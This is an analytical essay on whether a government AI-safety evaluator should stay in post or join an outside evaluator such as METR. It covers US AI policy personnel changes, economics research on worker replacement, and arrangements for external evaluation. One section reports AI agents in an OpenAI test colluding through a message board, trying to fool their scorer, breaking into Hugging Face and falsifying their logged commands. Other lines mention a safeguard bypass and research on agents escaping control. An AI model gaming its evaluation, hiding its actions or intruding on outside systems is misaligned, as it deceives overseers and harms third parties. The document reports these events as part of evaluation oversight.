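The halt lowers the value of the specialist's staying even if she keeps her tests. Suppose 30 of her 100 units came from outside researchers who used her published results. If her findings now reach only a few officials, her direct value falls to 70. A successor's value would fall too, so the counterfactual value of her staying might fall by less than 30. If the successor from the earlier example, whose value was 60 units, also lost 30%, the counterfactual value might fall from 40 to 28.

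### The move towards the White House

The directorship may have lost some of its authority before Fall took it. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the department chose Burns and then Fall. The officials were Michael Kratsios, who informally ran the White House science office in Trump's first term and now directs it, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

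Budd addressed his letter to the same two men. He sent copies to Lutnick and four other senior officials, but not to Fall. This suggests he did not expect the centre's director to be able to decide whether it could publish.

The Information reported that the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

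Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the President. Both could happen, because a tester whose results reach the White House quickly may affect more decisions but also face more pressure over what she reports. The specialist can judge which effect is stronger by checking whether officials act on unwelcome findings and whether anyone asks her to change them.

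The arrangement could also make the directorship harder to fill, because a strong candidate might hesitate to lead an office whose senior staff answer to someone else and whose reports may stay secret. There is no direct evidence that anyone has refused the job for this reason. If the department appoints a director, that person may control much less than Kelly did.

### Sacks, Clayton and the White House adviser's job

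The White House also took a little over six months to choose a new leader for its AI policy. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, left in late March 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's name and the testing centre's latest name both follow a September order for federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

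Several people shared the work in the meantime. Axios reported in June that Ryan Baasch, at the National Economic Council, was carrying on the approach of Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, who was also preparing to leave. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also become more important. Axios added that a senior adviser to Cairncross planned to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

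Clayton leads the four-member force rather than simply taking over Sacks's job, and he is also director of national intelligence. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, and Scott Kupor, the head of OPM. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority. Its influence therefore depends largely on the President's support and on the powers its members hold in their own agencies.

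Kupor's membership could matter to the testing centre because he can grant exemptions from the hiring order. If the force decided the government needed more evaluators, he could make it easier to hire them. There is no sign yet that he has done so for the centre.

Sacks kept some influence after he left. In July he publicly opposed restrictions on Chinese AI models, saying the restrictions would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump has since asked the advisory council that Sacks joined to report on the risks of AI. An official who leaves on good terms with the President can therefore continue to shape policy. The specialist could not count on similar access if she left because she disagreed with the administration.

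For both the White House job and the testing centre's directorship, the administration relied on someone who already had a demanding job. But an adviser who coordinates agencies can rely on their experts, while a testing centre needs its own. Clayton's appointment shows that the administration eventually wanted someone to lead AI policy, but it does not make it more likely that the specialist's replacement would be a good evaluator.

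### What one seat shows about refilling

Burns and Fall held the directorship for about 92 of the 642 days between Kelly's departure on 5 February 2025 and 9 November 2026. If nobody else held it permanently during the long gap, the centre had a permanent director for about 14% of that time.

The only quick replacement followed a removal, when the department already had another candidate. It did not announce a permanent successor within sixteen weeks after either Kelly or Fall left. These two cases are more relevant to an official who leaves by choice, but they are far too few to give a reliable probability.

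Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from very few cases. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. With no quick replacements in two cases, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%. If the department had replaced Fall within sixteen weeks, the estimate would have doubled to 50%. Because a single appointment would have changed the estimate that much, the specialist should give this evidence much less weight than her manager's record of replacing staff.

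Newspapers and members of Congress notice when the centre has no director, which gives the department a reason to appoint one. Few people outside the office would notice a vacant evaluator's post. But the White House is less likely to interfere in the choice of an evaluator, so a manager who gets permission to hire one may find it easier to choose an expert.

None of these departures shows how the administration would respond to a resignation in protest. That would become clear only if an official it wanted to keep left a continuing post and publicly blamed its policies. Kelly left with a hopeful message during a change of president, Burns did not choose to go, and Sacks moved to another role advising the same President.

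Fall is the hardest case to classify. He resigned less than six weeks after the reported halt to publication, and he may have objected to it. But he did not say so publicly, and the department maintains that his appointment was always temporary. Even if he left because of the halt, a private objection put no public pressure on the White House to reverse it. By November the centre had not resumed publishing its research.

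## How much an office's work depends on one person

If the specialist resigns, her colleagues may take over most of her tests, or the tests may stop. The centre published evaluations while it had no announced director, but this is weak evidence about what it would lose if an evaluator left.

Comparing an office's output before and after a resignation gives a misleading estimate of how much the work depended on the person who left, because people who leave differ from those who stay. The best evaluators get the most job offers, and some people resign because their office is already in decline. Suppose an office completes 12 evaluations a year. Its leaders cut its computing budget, an evaluator resigns in frustration, and the office completes only 8 the next year. Similar offices that had the same cut but lost nobody went from 12 evaluations to 9. The resignation therefore reduced the office's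 output by one evaluation, and the budget cut accounts for the other three.

Researchers look for changes of staff that have nothing to do with how well an office is doing. Some use unexpected deaths. Others use the rotation of managers between offices, or elections so close that the result was almost a matter of luck. They often subtract the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group, a method known as difference in differences. In the example:

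(8 − 12) − (9 − 12) = −1

An office can lose work in three ways when someone leaves. While the post is empty, any work that nobody else covers goes undone. The successor may then get less done than the person who left, even in the long run. Colleagues may also achieve less without that person. The comparison of the specialist's 100 units with a successor's 60 covers only the first two losses. Any loss among her colleagues is additional, unless her 100 units already include the help she gives them.

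### While the post is empty

The most precise estimates of how long a post stays empty come from private firms. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at firms with fewer than 30 employees. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died that year.

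In the first year after a death, the firms had on average 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms. The gap was 0.12 in the second year and then too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps in the first two years add up to 0.46 of a year's work by one person, or about five and a half months.

These firms had 14 employees on average, about the size of a government testing team. But their owners could hire without asking a committee, and the records exclude German civil servants. Five and a half months is therefore a reasonable estimate for an employer that wants a replacement and is free to look for one. In 2025, American agencies hired only about one person for every five who left, so a federal post may well stay empty longer.

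The remaining staff's pay also rose by about 0.6% in the year after a death. Over five years the increases came to €4,241 per death, about 13% of what the worker who died had earned in a year. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good worker at the usual wage would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more, so the increases suggest that replacing people is costly.

Jäger and colleagues fitted a model of the labour market to these results and estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The lower figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. Surveys of employers usually find a cost of about one month's pay, but they count only recruitment and training. The model also includes the value of what the lost worker knew and the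 expense of keeping colleagues from leaving, so its estimate covers both the time the post is empty and the time the successor is still learning.

The evidence on American agencies concerns their leaders. Piper and Lewis (2022) compared how federal executives rated their agencies' performance with how long the agencies' Senate-confirmed posts had been vacant. Agencies with vacancies of three or four years were rated about one standard deviation lower than agencies with consistent confirmed leadership. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this is the gap between an average agency and one rated below 84% of agencies. Piper and Lewis thought the most likely reasons were that vacancies shorten leaders' time horizons, lower morale and discourage important outside groups from investing in their relationship with the agency.

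An executive who resents a vacancy may rate her own agency harshly. In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2026) developed a better measure from the ratings of executives who work closely with the agencies they assess. They again found that agencies with vacancies had lower ratings.

This makes biased ratings a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the vacancies caused the poor performance. A president who cares little about an agency may leave its top posts empty and cut its budget. Good candidates may also refuse to lead an agency that is already in trouble. In either case, the agency might have performed badly even with a confirmed leader.

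Appointing an acting official may not solve the problem. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor who studies temporary leadership, thinks that acting officials generally hurt an agency's performance and accountability, though they sometimes bring expertise it needs. All this evidence is more relevant to the centre's lack of a permanent director than to the specialist's absence. The lack of a permanent director can make it harder for everyone to plan their work, whereas the specialist's absence would stop or weaken particular tests.

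### When the successor is better or worse

Two people can get very different results in the same kind of government job. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) examined 16 million public purchases in Russia. They compared prices for narrowly defined items, so that price differences would not simply reflect quality. Many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials, which let the researchers estimate how much the buyers mattered. Officials and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices. Buyers who paid low prices also did better on measures of spending quality, so they weren't just saving money by accepting worse goods.

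The 39% is a share of the variation in prices, not the amount by which a poor official overpays. It includes the effect of the organisation as well as that of the official, and the organisation stays the same when one official replaces another. A new evaluator would inherit the centre's software, procedures and managers, so the gap between her and the specialist should be smaller than the gap between two evaluators in different agencies.

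Best and colleagues also found that a rule favouring domestic suppliers improved results substantially, but only where ineffective officials applied it. A detailed testing protocol might likewise help a weak evaluator much more than a strong one. If so, the specialist could reduce the loss from her departure by writing one before she goes.

For managers, there is an estimate of how much difference one person makes to an entire office. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied offices of the Italian social security agency between 2011 and 2017. Managers rotated between offices, so she could compare the same office under different managers and the same manager in different offices. She calculated each office's productivity every quarter:

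productivity = weighted number of claims processed / (full-time staff × 3)

The weights allow for differences between types of claim, and the 3 is the number of months in a quarter. Replacing a manager with someone one standard deviation better, roughly the difference between an average manager and one in the top sixth, raised productivity by 10%.

Most of this gain came from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. An office that processes the same number of claims with nine people instead of ten is about 11% more productive. That saves the government money, but it would do little for a testing centre that already has too few evaluators.

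The best manager may not be the person who knows most about the subject. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025) found that competitive recruitment and better pay for the chief executives of Chilean public hospitals reduced hospital mortality by 8%, and that a change in the mix of patients did not explain the drop. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. Recruitment and pay changed together, so the result does not isolate the value of the training. It still suggests that a research manager such as Fall could direct the testing centre well, though not that he could do an evaluator's job.

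A new administration may also replace many people at once. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) used a regression discontinuity design to compare Brazilian municipalities where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with others where it narrowly lost. Municipalities on either side of such a close result should otherwise be much alike. The new parties brought in both managers and lower-level staff across several services. A working paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party and that the hiring took place within a few months.

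Test scores in schools run by the municipality were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after the governing party changed. This would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Local schools that the municipality did not run were unaffected, so a wider problem in the town is unlikely to explain the drop. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

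The municipal workforce grew after a change of party, so empty posts were probably not the cause. Pupils may have done worse because the replacements were worse, or because the upheaval disrupted the teachers who stayed. The test scores do not separate these effects, and dividing the total effect by the number of people replaced would not give the effect of one resignation. The Brazilian results matter most to the specialist if she expects the administration to replace much of her office.

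### What colleagues lose

Publication records make it possible to track scientists after a coauthor dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. These scientists had an average of 47 coauthors each in the data, for a total of 5,267 pairs. The study compared the coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors were still alive. It measured output by the number of papers each coauthor published, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

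After a star scientist died, coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that coauthors took time to use up the star's last ideas, and may not have fully felt the absence until they needed a new grant. Across 47 coauthors, the decline equals the full output of about two to four of them.

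Coauthors' output fell more if they worked on topics similar to the star's. The quarter whose topics were closest published 12.2% less. Working at the same institution made no difference, and neither did the star's connections to the panels that review federal grants. This suggests that coauthors lost ideas more than access to money, although the study could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as over journal editors.

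The deaths that hurt coauthors did not necessarily hurt their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened in 3,076 subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who had worked in them. Collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those subfields, relative to subfields whose stars were still alive. This drop is larger than in the earlier study, perhaps because it also includes papers that collaborators stopped writing when they moved to other topics.

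Meanwhile, researchers who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. There were far more of them than there were collaborators, so within five years their increase offset the whole fall in the collaborators' output. Most of the new contributors came from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. Fewer entered fields where the star's former collaborators could limit access to grants or journals.

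An expert can therefore help her colleagues while discouraging people with different ideas. But a government office is much harder to enter than a scientific field. Someone with a better way of testing biological models can't use the centre's classified information unless the centre hires them, with the hiring committee's approval. If the expert leaves, her colleagues may suffer the same loss without the newcomers who would make up for it. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to sciences where work is organised differently, let alone to government offices.

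The German evidence on worker deaths suggests that the effect on colleagues also depends on the job. Colleagues in the same occupation as the worker who died generally received higher pay, presumably because the firm needed them more. But when a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, people in other occupations earned less. A specialist's knowledge probably makes other people's work more valuable. If the biologist who designs a test leaves the centre, the engineer who writes its software may have less useful work to do. Pay is only an indirect measure of this, especially in government, where pay scales would hide much of the change.

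### How far the results apply to a small AI testing team

No study has measured what happens when an AI evaluator leaves a government, so the specialist has to judge how her office differs from the ones discussed above. Few people can do her job, which is a reason to expect a larger loss. Jäger and colleagues found that workers were more expensive to replace where few others nearby had the same occupation. NIST has complained of a shortage of candidates for its senior biological posts, and the White House's reported objection to Burns suggests that it may reject some qualified people. A small team may also have only one expert on a particular risk. If she is the only person who can design the team's biological tests, her departure could end that work even though the team loses only a tenth of its staff.

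Her resignation would probably affect her colleagues less than a star's death affects the star's coauthors. The stars came from roughly the top 5% of life scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues expected deaths among more ordinary researchers to have much less effect. Losing a typical evaluator would not resemble the death of a star, though losing someone like Paul Christiano might. Even if her colleagues lost as much as the stars' coauthors did, the total would depend on how many colleagues she had. For nine close colleagues, a fall of 5 to 8% each adds up to 0.45 to 0.72 of one person's output. If she were a term appointee with eight months left, much of this loss would not count, because she would have left anyway before her colleagues felt the full effect.

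Unlike someone who dies suddenly, someone who resigns can also prepare for leaving. Estimates based on unexpected deaths will exaggerate the loss from a resignation if the specialist hands over her work well, but may understate it if she resigns in anger and others follow her.

Political limits on what the office can do reduce the loss further. Suppose a team can complete 12 evaluations a year, but its leaders will use only 6. If a resignation cuts the team's capacity to 9, the leaders can still get their 6, provided the remaining staff can cover the same subjects. The halt to publication may have left the centre in a similar position, with more findings than it can use.

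But spare capacity can suddenly become valuable. In a dispute like the one over export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, an experienced evaluator may contribute more in two weeks than in the rest of the year. If she has left and her post is empty, the government may not find anyone else in time.

The loss would also be harder to observe than in these studies. An economist can count insurance claims or compare the prices of identical goods, but counting the centre's reports would not show whether a test was badly designed.

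### Working for leaders one disagrees with

An official's work may suffer if she stays under leaders she opposes. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) combined federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to identify officials whose party differed from the president's. Turnover among political appointees followed changes of president, but turnover in the civil service as a whole did not. Most career officials evidently stay under presidents they disagree with, although Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis found that senior executives are somewhat more likely to leave.

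Spenkuch and colleagues measured the performance of officers who manage government contracts, comparing the same officer under different presidents. When the presidency passes to the other party, an officer who shared the old president's party is at odds with the new one, but her ability and experience are much the same. This keeps possible differences in skill or type of work between Democratic and Republican officers from skewing the comparison.

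Contracts went further over budget when the responsible officer was politically at odds with the president. The increase was 8% of the average overrun, so if contracts planned at $1 million ran over by an average of $100,000, the mismatch would add $8,000. Spenkuch and colleagues thought the evidence fitted a general loss of morale among officials who disagree with the president.

The specialist disagrees with her leaders specifically about AI safety, and that disagreement may not follow party lines. The effect could be larger for her than for a contracting officer, because the disagreement concerns the purpose of her job. The effect could also be the opposite, since an evaluator who fears that her leaders will ignore a dangerous result may check it especially carefully to leave them no excuse to dismiss it.

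She should base her 100 units on what she achieves now, not on her best year under a president she supported. If her work has already suffered, using that best year would overestimate what the government loses when she leaves. The same officers did better when the president shared their party, so her motivation might return under different leaders.

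## What the same expert can do outside government

If the specialist leaves, she keeps her skill at designing tests but loses any power her post gave her to act on the results. She can judge an outside job more accurately by listing her current tasks and asking which she could still do there.

| Task | Could she do it outside government? |
|---|---|
| Supplying evidence for a decision that binds a company or another agency | Only by persuading the officials who decide |
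| Testing with classified information | Only if an agency clears her and gives her access |
| Speaking for the United States, for example to a foreign government | No |
| Designing tests | Yes |
| Testing a model that anyone can download | Yes |
| Testing an unreleased model | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Publishing results | Yes, within the limits she accepts in return for access |

A staff evaluator in government rarely has the power to make binding decisions, but officials who do may rely on her work. When the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, an outside evaluator could have tested the company's safeguards, but only the government could impose or lift the controls. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, suggested a similar division of labour in October, with independent auditors reporting to company boards and officials keeping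 the power to check compliance and enforce the law. He said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

Secret information is the other strong reason to test inside government. An evaluator checking whether a model could help build a weapon may need to compare its answers with classified facts. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at a hearing that federal experts in cyber security, biodefence and nuclear security must lead the testing of advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). If the specialist leaves, she is still bound by her secrecy agreements, so she cannot take this part of her expertise to another employer.

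Much of the remaining work overlaps with what outsiders already do. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems, tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025. METR's *Featured Research* marks those evaluations "No company involvement", because anyone can download the models. The federal centre has tested DeepSeek's models too. The government has also been willing to let outsiders run tests for it. Before the centre was renamed, it agreed to develop evaluations with the data company Scale AI, which would then run them, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

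Working for a government does not guarantee access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The American centre's agreements with developers are also voluntary. A government tester probably has more bargaining power than one at a non-profit, because a company that refuses her may worry about how other officials will react, but her office cannot force the company to give her access.

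### How outside evaluators get access

Anyone can test a released model as a paying customer. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, read its training records or question the people who built it, and the developer can attach conditions.

Those conditions used to be informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve what it published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies might escape their developers'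 control. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

Evaluators get their money in different ways. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses payment from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies in the form of tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. Anthropic pays directly for an evaluation by Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

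A developer can stop an evaluator's work by withdrawing access, even if donors cover all the salaries. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) called this a "lopsided power dynamic". An official who leaves to escape pressure from her political superiors may therefore face pressure from companies instead, since they can decide not to invite her back.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

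METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what an outside team can learn and how much it depends on its host. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, some of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

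METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They and the company agreed on seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The agreement excluded several matters a safety official would want to know about, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the company's systems, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

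OpenAI had planned to host the investigators for two days and show them about 285 transcripts of what agents did and thought. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end, they had received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

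The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. Some had also worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they ran. The team found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

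Without these important findings, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. But three people could not read so much material, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. METR said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. METR also acknowledged that it had made some judgement calls in drafting the report to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, but it stood by its conclusions.

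Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the arrangement "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some commenters on the LessWrong version objected to calling the investigation independent, because its scope was narrow and OpenAI controlled access. One wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The critics are right that only a government can guarantee such access, but the specialist's present office does not have that access. For now, she could probably learn more about an incident like this at METR than at the centre, and she could certainly tell the public more.

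### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day.

Anthropic had partly kept its promise by mid-October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions but not veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report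 and needed approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six embedded evaluators see. If the specialist joined METR, she might therefore spend her time on public models and never enter a developer's offices.

OpenAI moved more slowly and offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

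- Apollo Research would place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR would look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce would spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire would study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

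In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators would have no access to the company's internal chat, could talk to only some of its staff, and would not check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. Apollo could publish unfavourable findings, but could report what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently.

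Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator can receive every document she asks for and still miss a problem that an engineer was too afraid to mention.

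The White House accord of 29 September spread the idea to Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to four layers of checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal duty. It also provided for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company could choose its own auditor and method.

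On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By early December the accord had produced a timetable, while outsiders had begun work at Anthropic and signed contracts with OpenAI.

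### Whether outside evaluators need more people

The official may be replaceable in her new job as well as her old one. The value of her joining an outside evaluator therefore depends on whether it is short of people, money or something else.

Money seems to have become less of a problem for METR. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is about seven times the federal centre's annual allocation of $10 million and close to what Britain's institute gets in a year, although donors may pay their commitments to METR over several years. METR also gets free computing. It estimated that it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in its six-day investigation, which would be 4% of the federal centre's annual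 allocation.

Other evaluators may have less money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that the field still lacked a viable business model. He could be right even though one non-profit is well funded, and a smaller evaluator may be unable to pay an excellent candidate.

METR is also small. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. The centre is probably about the same size, since a rough estimate is that its allocation would pay for 33 people, but it has to cover far more subjects for the rest of government. The six people at Anthropic would be almost a quarter of METR's listed technical staff, if all of them are technical. With OpenAI's new agreements and six companies looking for external auditors by the end of the year, demand for experienced evaluators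 must be growing quickly, perhaps faster than new ones can learn the work. That makes it less likely that an equally good candidate would be available if the specialist didn't take the job.

Pay suggests the opposite. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so it can compete for people a federal agency could not afford. Candidates may have to pass technical interviews, take-home tests and a paid trial of about two days. Given this pay and screening, METR might hire everyone who meets its standard, as Jane Street does, or it might have a fixed number of places. She can ask which is true, and whom METR would hire if she said no.

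She should also ask what she could work on. Anthropic admitted six METR employees, and there is no reason to think it would admit a seventh just because METR had hired one. If access is what limits an evaluator's work, an extra expert adds less than her ability suggests. An official who could persuade developers to share more of their records might be worth more to METR than a better programmer.

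### Where former officials went

Few officials have left the centre publicly enough to follow, but those who have went on to quite different work. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead a team that brings the company's models to schools, non-profits and researchers. This may do a lot of good, but it is not independent testing, so a similar job would not replace the tests an official ran at the centre.

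Paul Christiano had already done much for outside evaluation before he joined the government, since METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center before becoming a separate organisation in December 2023. He has now returned to the center, and his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board gives him a say in how a developer is governed, which he never had as a federal official. Rob Reich returned to Stanford University, where he can write about AI policy without a department's approval.

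Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan at the White House science office. He left in August 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has continued to publish essays on AI policy. He had broadly supported the administration's approach, so his case is weak evidence of how it would treat a critic.

The people in these four cases were prominent before they entered government. A junior evaluator would have more trouble getting a board seat or a wide readership, though she might move more easily into ordinary technical work at METR or Apollo. None of the cases shows what the government lost when the person left.

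### The case for leaving and the case for staying

People who work outside government value independence most. METR calls its independent funding "crucial for our ability to pursue the most promising research directions". It has also kept publishing since the White House reportedly stopped the federal centre from doing so in June 2026. In the following five months, it released evaluations of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Hugging Face investigation and two reviews of Anthropic's risk report. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about AI incidents. The specialist might therefore continue some of her work explaining results to officials, but she would speak to Congress as an outsider and could not attend classified briefings.

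An outside job may also be more secure than a term appointment, because a non-profit with several years' funding can offer a permanent contract. But the job depends on donors, who may lose interest in AI testing or decide that AI companies should pay for it.

Those who want the government to test or verify for itself, such as Cantwell and Kupor, stress authority. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. A company can welcome evaluators for those reasons and still decide for itself what to do with their findings.

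The authority argument is stronger for an official whose findings regularly lead to decisions than for one whose reports go unread. The specialist can test it by listing the decisions her work affected in the past year and asking which of them an outside report could also have affected. She has a good case for leaving if most of those decisions were based on published evaluations, and for staying if they were based on two classified warnings, even if she published nothing.

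The specialist would face the same uncertainty about test results in either job. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model. Outside government, though, she could publish her methods and let other researchers find the mistakes.

### Getting back into government

An official who leaves may be able to return. Beth Cameron ran the White House's pandemic directorate twice, and in between she worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on a global index of countries' readiness for epidemics. That job kept her in the field and in touch with the people who later hired her. The specialist could hope for a similar return under the next president.

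Working at an evaluator such as METR could help her return in the same way. METR belongs to NIST's consortium on AI safety, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, so she would keep working with governments. She would also keep her technical skills current, which matters in a field where a test can become too easy within months.

A job at an AI company could do the opposite. The White House reportedly objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, and the same officials might distrust an evaluator who had spent a year working in Anthropic's offices, even if METR paid her. A different administration might distrust someone from a company that had been close to President Trump. The specialist cannot know which employers will be unpopular in 2029, but a non-profit that has tested models from several companies is a safer choice than any one of those companies.

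Ethics rules also make a company job more awkward. For a year after joining the government, an official generally needs her agency's permission to work on a specific matter that involves a former employer. Someone who came from Anthropic might therefore be unable to test its models when the centre needed her to. If she still owned Anthropic shares, conflict-of-interest law would normally require her to sell them, obtain a waiver or stay away from decisions that affect their value. If she starts negotiating for a job with a developer while still in government, she must stop working on matters that affect its finances, so she should speak to an ethics official first.

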